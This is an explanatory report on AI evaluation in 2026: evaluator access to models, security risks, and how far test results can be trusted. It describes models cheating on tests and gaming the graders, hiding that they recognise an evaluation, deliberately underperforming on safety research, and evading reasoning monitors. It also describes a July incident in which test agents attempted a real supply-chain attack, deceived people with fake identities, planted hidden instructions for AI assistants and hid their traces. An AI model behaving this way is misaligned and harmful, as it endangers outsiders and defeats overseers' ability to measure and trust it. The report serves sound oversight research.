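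The second reason follows the order's logic that the government sees a model before others do. It is a good reason to delay access for hundreds of companies, any of which might leak or misuse the model, but a weaker one for delaying a small team of allied testers whose job is to find weaknesses before release. In the hypothetical timetable, British testers would start on 31 March if they counted as trusted partners, four weeks before the public launch. If the developer went public straight after the American review, the British testers would have no time to test before launch. The two governments could also test at the same time, as they did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024.

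The Russian newspaper Kommersant, which relies on Politico's reporting, says in *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) that the companies did not object and that Anthropic limited UK AISI's access to Claude Mythos 5.1 after the request. But Ruberry had reported on 9 September, more than two weeks before the request became public, that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model. Either the White House had asked earlier than the reports suggest, or Anthropic at first had its own reason for declining.

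On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and American developers could again give Britain early access to their models. Reuters, in a story carried by The Straits Times, saw this as a sign of a softer attitude to international safety work. It was a noticeable change for Trump, who, according to Kommersant, had said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters.

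UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about a week before its release, which fits the reported reversal. It is unclear whether American agencies still have to finish their tests before the British can start. The White House made the September request privately and apparently withdrew it privately, so it could repeat the request for the next model without changing any published rule.

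## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let private testers work inside their offices as embedded evaluators, with access to internal systems that outside testers rarely see. How much testers can find depends on which parts of a model they can use, what the company discloses, and how much time they are given.

### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access by how far inside a model the tester can look. At the lowest level, testers use the finished product like any customer. They can find out whether a customer can get around the safeguards, but only after the model is released.

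Black-box access lets testers send prompts to an unreleased model and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. This access can include a version of the model without trained refusals and the option to switch off the classifiers. Testers can then tell whether a model failed a dangerous task because it lacked the ability or because it refused, which is often unclear from the finished product.

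With grey-box access, testers can also retrain the model on their own data and see the probability it gives to each possible next word. They can use these probabilities to calculate directly how likely a particular harmful answer is, even if it is rare. If a model gives that answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who sees only its answers needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

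White-box access lets testers read and change all of the model's internal activity. They can check whether a model has an ability that it hides however it is prompted, for instance by suppressing the activity that occurs when it recognises a test and seeing whether its behaviour changes. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried this on a closed model.

Company records can show whether the company's own tests found something that its public report leaves out, which access to the model alone cannot. The paper therefore treats information as a separate dimension, ranging from a list of safeguards to training data and full internal test reports. A company that wants to disclose less can offer an attestation, a formal statement that something is true. OpenAI once gave METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results,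 and METR had to rely on that statement.

Testers given one to three weeks usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they cannot build new tests or repeat failed ones. Charnock and colleagues recommend at least 20 business days, a figure from an EU code that requires "appropriate" access. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. During a longer test, however, the developer may change the model and release a version different from the one the testers examined.

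More of one dimension only partly makes up for less of another. Testers who can see the model's probabilities need fewer attempts and therefore less time, but a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour) is very hard to find from the model's answers alone, even for testers who have all the training data. The paper combines model access and information into three levels. According to the paper, companies could already offer the middle level, grey-box access with substantial information, without significant security risks.

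### The case for working inside the company

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could also do damage inside the company long before release, for instance by tampering with its successor. Safety also depends partly on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to an alarm. Apollo has a stake in this argument, since it was becoming an embedded evaluator itself.

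METR's earlier work supports the point about procedures. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had carried out a similar exercise at OpenAI, with similar results. Testing the models alone would have missed these weaknesses, which were in the companies' systems.

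### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier AI company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to embedded evaluators, and committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not the others did. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) reports that the team's six members can use internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analyses, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

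METR had been working at Anthropic since 12 August on a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

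METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main measurement, based on an index of benchmark scores, was a 1.9-fold speed-up (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were near 1.3 or 3, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

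The factor of two matters because Anthropic's policy treats a doubling in the pace of AI progress as one way to cross its threshold for automated AI research. In its public risk report in August, the company acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Given this uncertainty, nobody could tell whether the true figure was above or below two, so the public version sounded more confident than the evidence allowed.

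METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public report did not show how close Anthropic's own estimate was to that threshold.

The public still cannot check much of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could "accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose the redactions and describe the kinds of evidence removed. It also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert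 who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

Access does not seem to have made METR reluctant to criticize Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and judged that it did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and imprecise questions. Anthropic gave METR wider access afterwards.

Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish. They include SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic pays. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It also acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc,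 2026) reports that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better.

### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman made a similar pledge on 12 September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that he promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but that the programme OpenAI announced in November appears much more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "scoped rules of access".

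| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The company's risk assessments, starting with the speed of AI research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, in training, tests and internal use | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Staff and time | Six people with ongoing access; the first study took eleven weeks | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
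| Publication | No company veto | Two public reports | Transluce controls its report but may publish nothing about internal-only models |
| Redaction | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Disclosure of limits | METR may say whether redactions affected its findings | Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions | Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI declined |

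At OpenAI, METR will focus on misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study the models' internal activity, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve safety. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks much like contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. He welcomes the choice of evaluators but considers the programme a retreat from Altman's pledge.

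OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs, but Transluce takes no payment from it. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. It can also ask evaluators to delay publication. By comparison, METR published its study of Anthropic a week after finishing the work.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most damaging restriction, because the main reason to put evaluators inside a company is to examine models before the public gets them. Transluce will test at least one such model, but only OpenAI and the board committee that oversees its safety will see the results. Apollo may publish what employees tell it in interviews only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule guards against publishing rumours, but OpenAI could keep an awkward fact out of the report by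 declining to attest to it. Apollo could then reveal that OpenAI had declined, which gives OpenAI some reason not to abuse the rule.

None of the four evaluators appears to have published findings from the programme by early December, when Transluce's access was only beginning.

### Security risks of wider access

Companies have good reasons to limit access. A tester who can see a model's output probabilities may be able to work out its size and architecture, and a dishonest tester could use a version that doesn't refuse requests to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several developers may also carry knowledge from one to another without meaning to, a risk that applies to METR, which has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

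Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, map these dangers systematically. Their matrix sets six types of access, from sending prompts to using a company's computing infrastructure, against seven risks:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities
- manipulation of the model
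- ways around its safeguards
- accidental exposure of secrets
- stolen login credentials
- access that continues after the work has ended

The matrix gives each combination a provisional severity rating, so a developer can match protections to the access a test requires instead of refusing outsiders altogether. Google, which has an interest in how much outsiders may see, supported the project. But the project also drew on consultations with 39 experts, including evaluators as well as AI companies.

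Two attacks on METR show the risks of stolen credentials and accidental exposure. In March 2026, according to METR (2026), attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. A stolen key to an unreleased model without safeguards would have been much more dangerous. In May, attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. It called both incidents near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

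The proposed protections follow ordinary security practice. Evaluators get only the access they need, for a limited time, and the developer keeps records of what they do. Hurel and colleagues divide responsibility for these measures between developers and evaluators. If evaluators work on site or through a controlled connection, the model's weights can stay on the developer's servers. Anthropic and OpenAI both give evaluators company devices and workspace, which reduces the risk that an attack on an evaluator's own systems will expose the model.

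Another option is a secure enclave, an isolated computing environment in which auditors can run tests on sensitive material without taking a copy. Carly Tryens, writing for the auditing nonprofit AVERI, calls it a "middle ground" between sharing everything and sharing nothing (quoted in *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026). Enclaves are inconvenient because all parties have to be online at the same time.

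None of these measures can stop an evaluator from remembering one developer's training plans while working with a rival. Confidentiality agreements help, and OpenAI's rules include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. Anthropic says its redactions of METR's study were partly meant to address competition between developers, so better computer security would not have made them unnecessary.

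### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei cited bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees as a precedent for embedded evaluators. US regulators keep teams of examiners at the largest banks, which cannot choose their examiners or send them away. By law, federal examiners can inspect all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. If they find unsafe practices, their agency can order the bank to stop, fine it or remove its executives.

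METR sees only what Anthropic agrees to show it, and cannot order a change or stop a release. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and that METR is too small and too close to the industry. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR's critical reviews are evidence against outright capture, but they do not remove the conflict of interest.

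Anthropic could stop paying Accenture after a harsh report. National banks also cover their regulator's costs, but through compulsory fees that they cannot withhold, so payment by the supervised company is not in itself the problem. Miles Brundage of AVERI has raised the idea of a common fund paid for by the industry, which would weaken the link between a company's money and its evaluator's verdict. AVERI takes no cash from frontier AI companies but accepts free use of their models.

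A bank examiner can compare a bank's capital with a legal minimum, but an AI evaluator with the same powers would have no comparable rulebook. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, so it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety. This makes redactions more harmful, because other researchers need the underlying evidence to develop such methods. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, also said that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access.

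Private evaluators have one advantage over bank examiners, whose reports are confidential. METR, for example, can tell the public that Anthropic may have crossed a warning line and that Anthropic removed much of the evidence.

### What private evaluators and governments can each do

Private evaluators can publish their findings about American models, whereas the US testing centre has largely not published its own. They can also work inside several companies without the diplomatic permission that complicated UK AISI's access in September.

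Governments know more about hostile states and weapons, and can use classified information to design tests. They can also require access by law and act on what testers find. METR could not make Anthropic respond to its review, but the Commerce Department's order in June led the company to withdraw two models.

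## Studies of how far test results can be trusted

Testers with wide access to a model can still get a misleading result if they stop the model too early, run it too few times or set tasks that are too easy. The model can also distort the result by cheating, by behaving differently when it recognises the test, or by not trying. In 2025 and 2026, METR, OpenAI and the British and US testing bodies measured the size of some of these errors.

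### Computing budgets

Testers usually limit how many tokens an agent can use on a task, which saves money and keeps comparisons fair. Until late 2025 the limit rarely mattered, because most models got stuck before they reached it. In March 2026 UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security firm Irregular, reported that newer models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual limit. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and the models solved about 8% of its hacking tasks only after using more than 10 million.

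Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. For example, if going from 10 to 20 million tokens adds four points, the next four points require another 20 million tokens and the four after that another 40 million.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) examined whether more inference compute also helps on tasks other than hacking. They tested three successive models each from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, with ten attempts per task. The models could summarise their earlier work when it grew too long and submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half of the attempts, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right.

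| Benchmark | Subject | Largest usual budget, in tokens | Raised budget, in tokens | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line computer work | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
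| HealthBench | Medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in the first two rows varied widely, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The software gains were small partly because McFadyen and colleagues started from the largest budget in common use. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on the same two software benchmarks when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens. A tester using a budget at the low end of common practice would therefore have missed much of what these models could do.

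On HealthBench, extra tokens hardly helped, but counting the best of a model's answers instead of its first raised the score by 14.2 points. That gain overstates the practical benefit, because a patient cannot tell which answer is best, and the models sometimes replaced a good answer with a worse one. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points with software feedback on which ones were right, and 9.3 points without it. Such feedback is realistic in hacking, where an attacker can see whether a break-in has worked, but not in most other work.

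A low token limit also distorts comparisons between models. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and newer models have improved most on those. When UK AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of hacking tasks that the best models could complete with 80% reliability rose from about 2 hours of human work to 14. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit. If task length doubled every 4.7 months at the lower limit, it would double about every 2.9 months at the higher one (4.7 ÷ 1.6). A government that relied on the low-limit figures would underestimate the models' capabilities and overestimate how much time it has to prepare. Despite the average improvement, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

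UK AISI's remedy is to publish a curve showing the score at each token budget, so that readers can see whether the model was still improving when testing stopped. A single attempt is affordable, costing about $10 on average at the 50-million-token limit and never more than $60, but a full evaluation needs many tasks and many attempts. Testers may also stop before the model reaches its best score. All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined on hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. A flat curve can also mislead, because a time limit or poor handling of the model's memory may have stopped its progress. UK AISI is working on ways to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones.

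Irregular proposes another measure, cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high at small budgets, where few attempts succeed, and rises again at very large ones, where the model spends tokens on hopeless attempts. The minimum is an estimate of what an attacker would have to pay, which a success rate alone does not show.

### Zero successes in 30 runs

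Even with a large budget, a few runs provide little information about rare successes. UK AISI cautioned that its March samples were large enough to show the effect of the budget but too small to estimate true success rates precisely.

Suppose a model attempts a hacking task 30 times and fails every time. If its true success rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of 30 failures is (1 − p)³⁰. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.095, because 0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05. At 95% confidence, the result is therefore compatible with any success rate from zero to about 9.5%. (A two-sided interval, which reserves half of the 5% for errors in the other direction, would extend to 11.6%.)

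At a success rate of 9.5%, 1,000 attempts would produce about 95 successes. An attacker may need only one, and would have a 63% chance of getting it within ten attempts.

A model's true success rate may be very low and still be dangerous. A model that succeeds on average once in 200 attempts would fail all 30 runs of a test 86% of the time. Yet an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would succeed at least once more than 99% of the time. How reassuring 30 failures are therefore depends on how often an attacker can try and whether a failed attempt alerts the victim.

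More runs would help, but the number required grows quickly. Testers would need 299 runs without a success to bring the upper limit on the success rate down to 1%, and about 3,000 to bring it down to 0.1%. At $10 a run, 299 runs cost about $3,000 for one task and about $212,000 for 71 tasks, the number of hacking tasks in the study by McFadyen and colleagues. UK AISI has released a free tool, optstop, that continues testing tasks with uncertain results and stops testing those with precise or stable enough results. This saves runs, but a small sample can still miss a rare success.

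Running a test more times also does not help if the same fault affects every run. If a broken tool made the task impossible, testers would learn no more about the model from 300 failures than from one. They have to read the records of the runs to find such faults and to check how a model succeeded.

### Cheating

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that every model it examined tried to cheat at least some of the time without being prompted to. UK AISI counts a model as cheating when it tries to reach its goal through a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or that the rules forbid. In its capture-the-flag tests, some models searched the internet for the solution, attacked systems other than the target or probed the testing software for the answer.

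Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates for the five models, each over 475 runs:

| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

If the runs were independent, chance would produce a gap in cheating rates as large as the one between the first and last models well under 1% of the time. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 could easily be due to chance. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often, and UK AISI suspects that the rate depends largely on how a developer trains its models. An AI monitor counted the cases of cheating and may have missed some, so the true rates could be higher.

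When the testers asked the models about their cheating afterwards, the models did not reliably acknowledge it and called it wrong less than half the time. They often described their actions accurately but considered them allowed, and some may have misunderstood the rules. Many models also cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning, though in other cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

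In one case the testers had accidentally made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach UK AISI's own testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

The US centre had studied the problem in December 2025, counting only cheating that worked. It used an AI tool to search the records of its old tests, and people confirmed each success. NIST reports that cheating produced the solution in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, and in 4.8% on the centre's version of CVE-Bench, in which a model has to exploit a particular known software flaw. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, models looked up the answer in 0.1% of runs and satisfied the automatic marking without fixing the problem in 0.2%.

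These averages can understate the effect on a single model. CAISI found that only OpenAI's o4-mini had gamed the marking on SWE-benchVerified, doing so on five of 498 tasks, which made its score one percentage point too high. On CVE-Bench, several models found ways around the flaw they were supposed to exploit. GPT-4o, for instance, flooded a server with data until it stopped responding, and the automatic marking counted this as a success. The same attack would have made a real victim's server just as unavailable, but the score was meant to measure a more demanding skill.

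Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. Every model tried to guess the flag on at least one Cybench task, but none succeeded. The low American figures are therefore consistent with the higher British ones, which include failed attempts.

According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the centre now runs programming tests offline. In hacking tests, it lets models install software but visit only approved websites. It also rewrote vague rules, such as a ban on looking up "any additional information", which seemed to forbid reasonable research as well as cheating. It recommends that several AI reviewers read the test records and that testers mark a run as failed if the model broke the rules.

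The AI reviewers became much more reliable when CAISI gave them the intended solution, and clearer rules reduced false alarms, but it did not report how much less the models cheated afterwards. Cutting off internet access may also make a model do worse in the test than it would for real attackers, who can look things up.

People review the test records before UK AISI publishes capability results, and to the best of the institute's knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated those results. But the review only works if reviewers notice the cheating, and it takes time that testers often lack before a release. Cheating can still undermine a whole assessment. According to UK AISI, it significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

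### Evaluation awareness

Cheating on tests usually makes a model look more capable than it is. Evaluation awareness can also make it look better behaved than it is, if it follows rules more carefully when it detects signs of a test.

In April 2026 UK AISI published an experiment on what an agent could learn about its tester. Staff placed the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox on the institute's research platform. Despite their first countermeasures, the agent worked out the institute's name, the identity of one of its operators, and when the institute had done some of its research. An agent that knows it is inside a testing institute could easily guess that it is being tested. The experiment showed what information was available to an agent, but a model might not change its behaviour in response.

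Models also suspect that they are being tested when they have found no evidence of it. In December 2026 UK AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Testers could compare its behaviour in those cases with its behaviour in the other 4%, where it did not voice the thought, but that sample would be small, and the scenarios that raised no suspicion might differ in other ways too.

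To interpret the 96% figure, testers also need to know how often the model suspects it is being tested during ordinary use. If that rate is just as high, the figure is less worrying, because the suspicion would not make the model behave differently in tests. But if the model suspected a test in only 5% of real tasks, the results would be misleading, because they would mostly record its behaviour in a state that is rare in actual use.

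OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra raised a similar problem. Transformer reports that Astra mentioned that it was being tested much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Because Astra writes down less of its reasoning in general, these mentions may understate how often it recognized a test. Apollo Research, which tested the model for deception and sabotage, concluded that this limited what its results could show.

Testers have three main remedies for models recognising tests, none of them complete. They can remove clues from the test environment, but UK AISI's first attempt left enough clues for an agent to identify the institute. They can use tasks from real work, as OpenAI did when it had Astra redo the final step of its employees' coding sessions. This is more realistic, but the simulated tools might still reveal that it is a test. With white-box access, they can also suppress the internal activity linked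 to recognising a test, but outside evaluators had apparently not tried this on a closed model by January 2026.

Testers noticed the problem by reading the model's reasoning, but this method is becoming less dependable. OpenAI found that models of Astra's class could evade the monitors that read their reasoning, mainly when instructed to try. Transformer reports that Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at the company, nevertheless said he was "deeply worried" by the trend and that such monitoring "has no good substitute now".

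### Withheld effort

A model can also fail at something it is able to do, which researchers call sandbagging when it is deliberate. OpenAI investigated a case in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), after staff saw GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles.

The company gave Astra matched coding tasks, some framed as safety research and others as research to make models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items with the safety framing and about 16% with the capabilities framing. Since the tasks were matched, a lack of skill is unlikely to explain the gap. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

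The safety results alone would have understated Astra's demonstrated ability by more than a third (6 ÷ 16 = 37.5%). Even 16% may be too low, because if Astra had held back equally under both framings, the two scores would have matched and the comparison would not have detected it.

The drop was associated with Astra's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. Refusals would also have been easier to account for. When Astra refused virology questions, OpenAI could count the refusals and calculate an adjusted score, but there is nothing obvious to count when a model quietly does poor work.

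OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. The matched test exposed it, but staff already suspected it and knew which framing to vary. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause, so it is unclear what the company should change in training. In late 2025, UK AISI had used an "auditing game" to evaluate ten methods of detecting sandbagging. Such games are useful because the organisers know which models are holding back, whereas someone testing a new model does not know its true ability.

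### Tests that models outgrow

When a model gets nearly everything right, a test can no longer measure how good it is. METR's time horizon shows why. METR rates each task by how long it takes a human expert, then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. In its usual form, the curve gives the chance of success on a task of length t as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

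To estimate h, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, testers need tasks that the model often fails. Suppose the longest tasks in a suite take eight hours and the model solves 90% of them. The estimate then depends on β, which describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 2, h is 24 hours, and if β is 1, h is 72 hours. Choosing between them means assuming how the model would perform on tasks longer than any in the suite.

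Most tasks behind METR's original time horizon estimates took people eight hours or less, and in February 2026 METR (2026) reported that models had nearly outgrown even its expanded suite. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote METR's David Rein, as quoted by Understanding AI. Small choices in the analysis also began to matter more. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, the time horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, and those of older models changed less.

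The rate of improvement seems more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. The analysis could not rule out that METR's stronger human testers took the harder tasks, which might bias the trend.

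A steady doubling time can still be misleading, because equal proportional increases in the time tasks take people are not equally hard for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for the systems. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

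Hacking tests have the same problem. Help Net Security reported in *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* that by May 2026 the latest models were beginning to exceed what UK AISI's self-contained tasks could measure. Later, the two Astra models could not be told apart by success rate on the harder Zero Energy range.

The remedy is harder tests, and METR introduced some in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones that require judgement. Longer tasks make it possible to measure somewhat more capable models, but they are expensive to try out on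 people. Cotra notes that METR more often has to guess how long people would take on long tasks, so adding them can replace one source of uncertainty with another.

The models showed clearer limits on the open-ended tasks. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A computer cannot check such work, so each result depends on the opinion of human graders, who are slow and may disagree. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests but said that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

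## The July 2026 incident during British cyber tests

In late July 2026, UK AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. It had seven models attempt hacking challenges on the two ranges, in 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted on the live internet against people and organisations unconnected to the test. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, counts 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July. UK AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

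### What the agents did

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Such a gap would rarely arise by chance if the runs were independent, but they were not fully independent. One agent posted public messages on GitHub, a platform where programmers share code, offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left.

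The other five models stayed within the exercise, but they had only 44 runs between them, or about nine each. A model that went outside the exercise in a fifth of its runs would still have about a 13% chance of staying within it in all nine (0.8⁹ ≈ 0.13).

A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions during a sustained attempt at a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people use. The agent submitted such code to a real open-source project, researched its maintainers, and created fake identities to pressure one of them into approving the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

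The agent also sent people messages and files to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. Elsewhere, it left hidden instructions for any AI assistant that read them. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. UK AISI had never before seen a model it was testing try to manipulate real people.

### How the institute found out, and what prevented harm

On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. Staff started reviewing its activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code. Within an hour of the alert they had stopped every run and isolated the machines.

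The response to the alert was fast, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. The alert came from general monitoring of the institute's network, so an agent that had not needed Tor might have continued for longer.

People outside the institute stopped the attack. The project's maintainer refused the code despite pressure from the fake accounts. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in an isolated environment built for handling malicious software. UK AISI concedes that the outcome in several cases was close and depended on human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent. The institute worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and to notify the users it had contacted.

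The institute stressed that no agent had broken out of its sandbox or attacked the institute's own systems. This offers limited reassurance, because the sandbox had an intentional opening to the internet and so did not protect anyone outside the institute from the agents.

### Why the setup had seemed normal

UK AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that this was standard in the institute's hacking tests at the time. The institute had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

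UK AISI had some warning, because on 21 July, four days before the first of the 19 actions, it reported that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. Models had already broken the rules of tests, but their deception of real people was new in July.

Switching off the developers' classifiers was also common practice, because these filters can hide a model's abilities. But the filters would probably have helped here. Anthropic later examined three similar incidents in its own tests and found that the hacking classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all of them.

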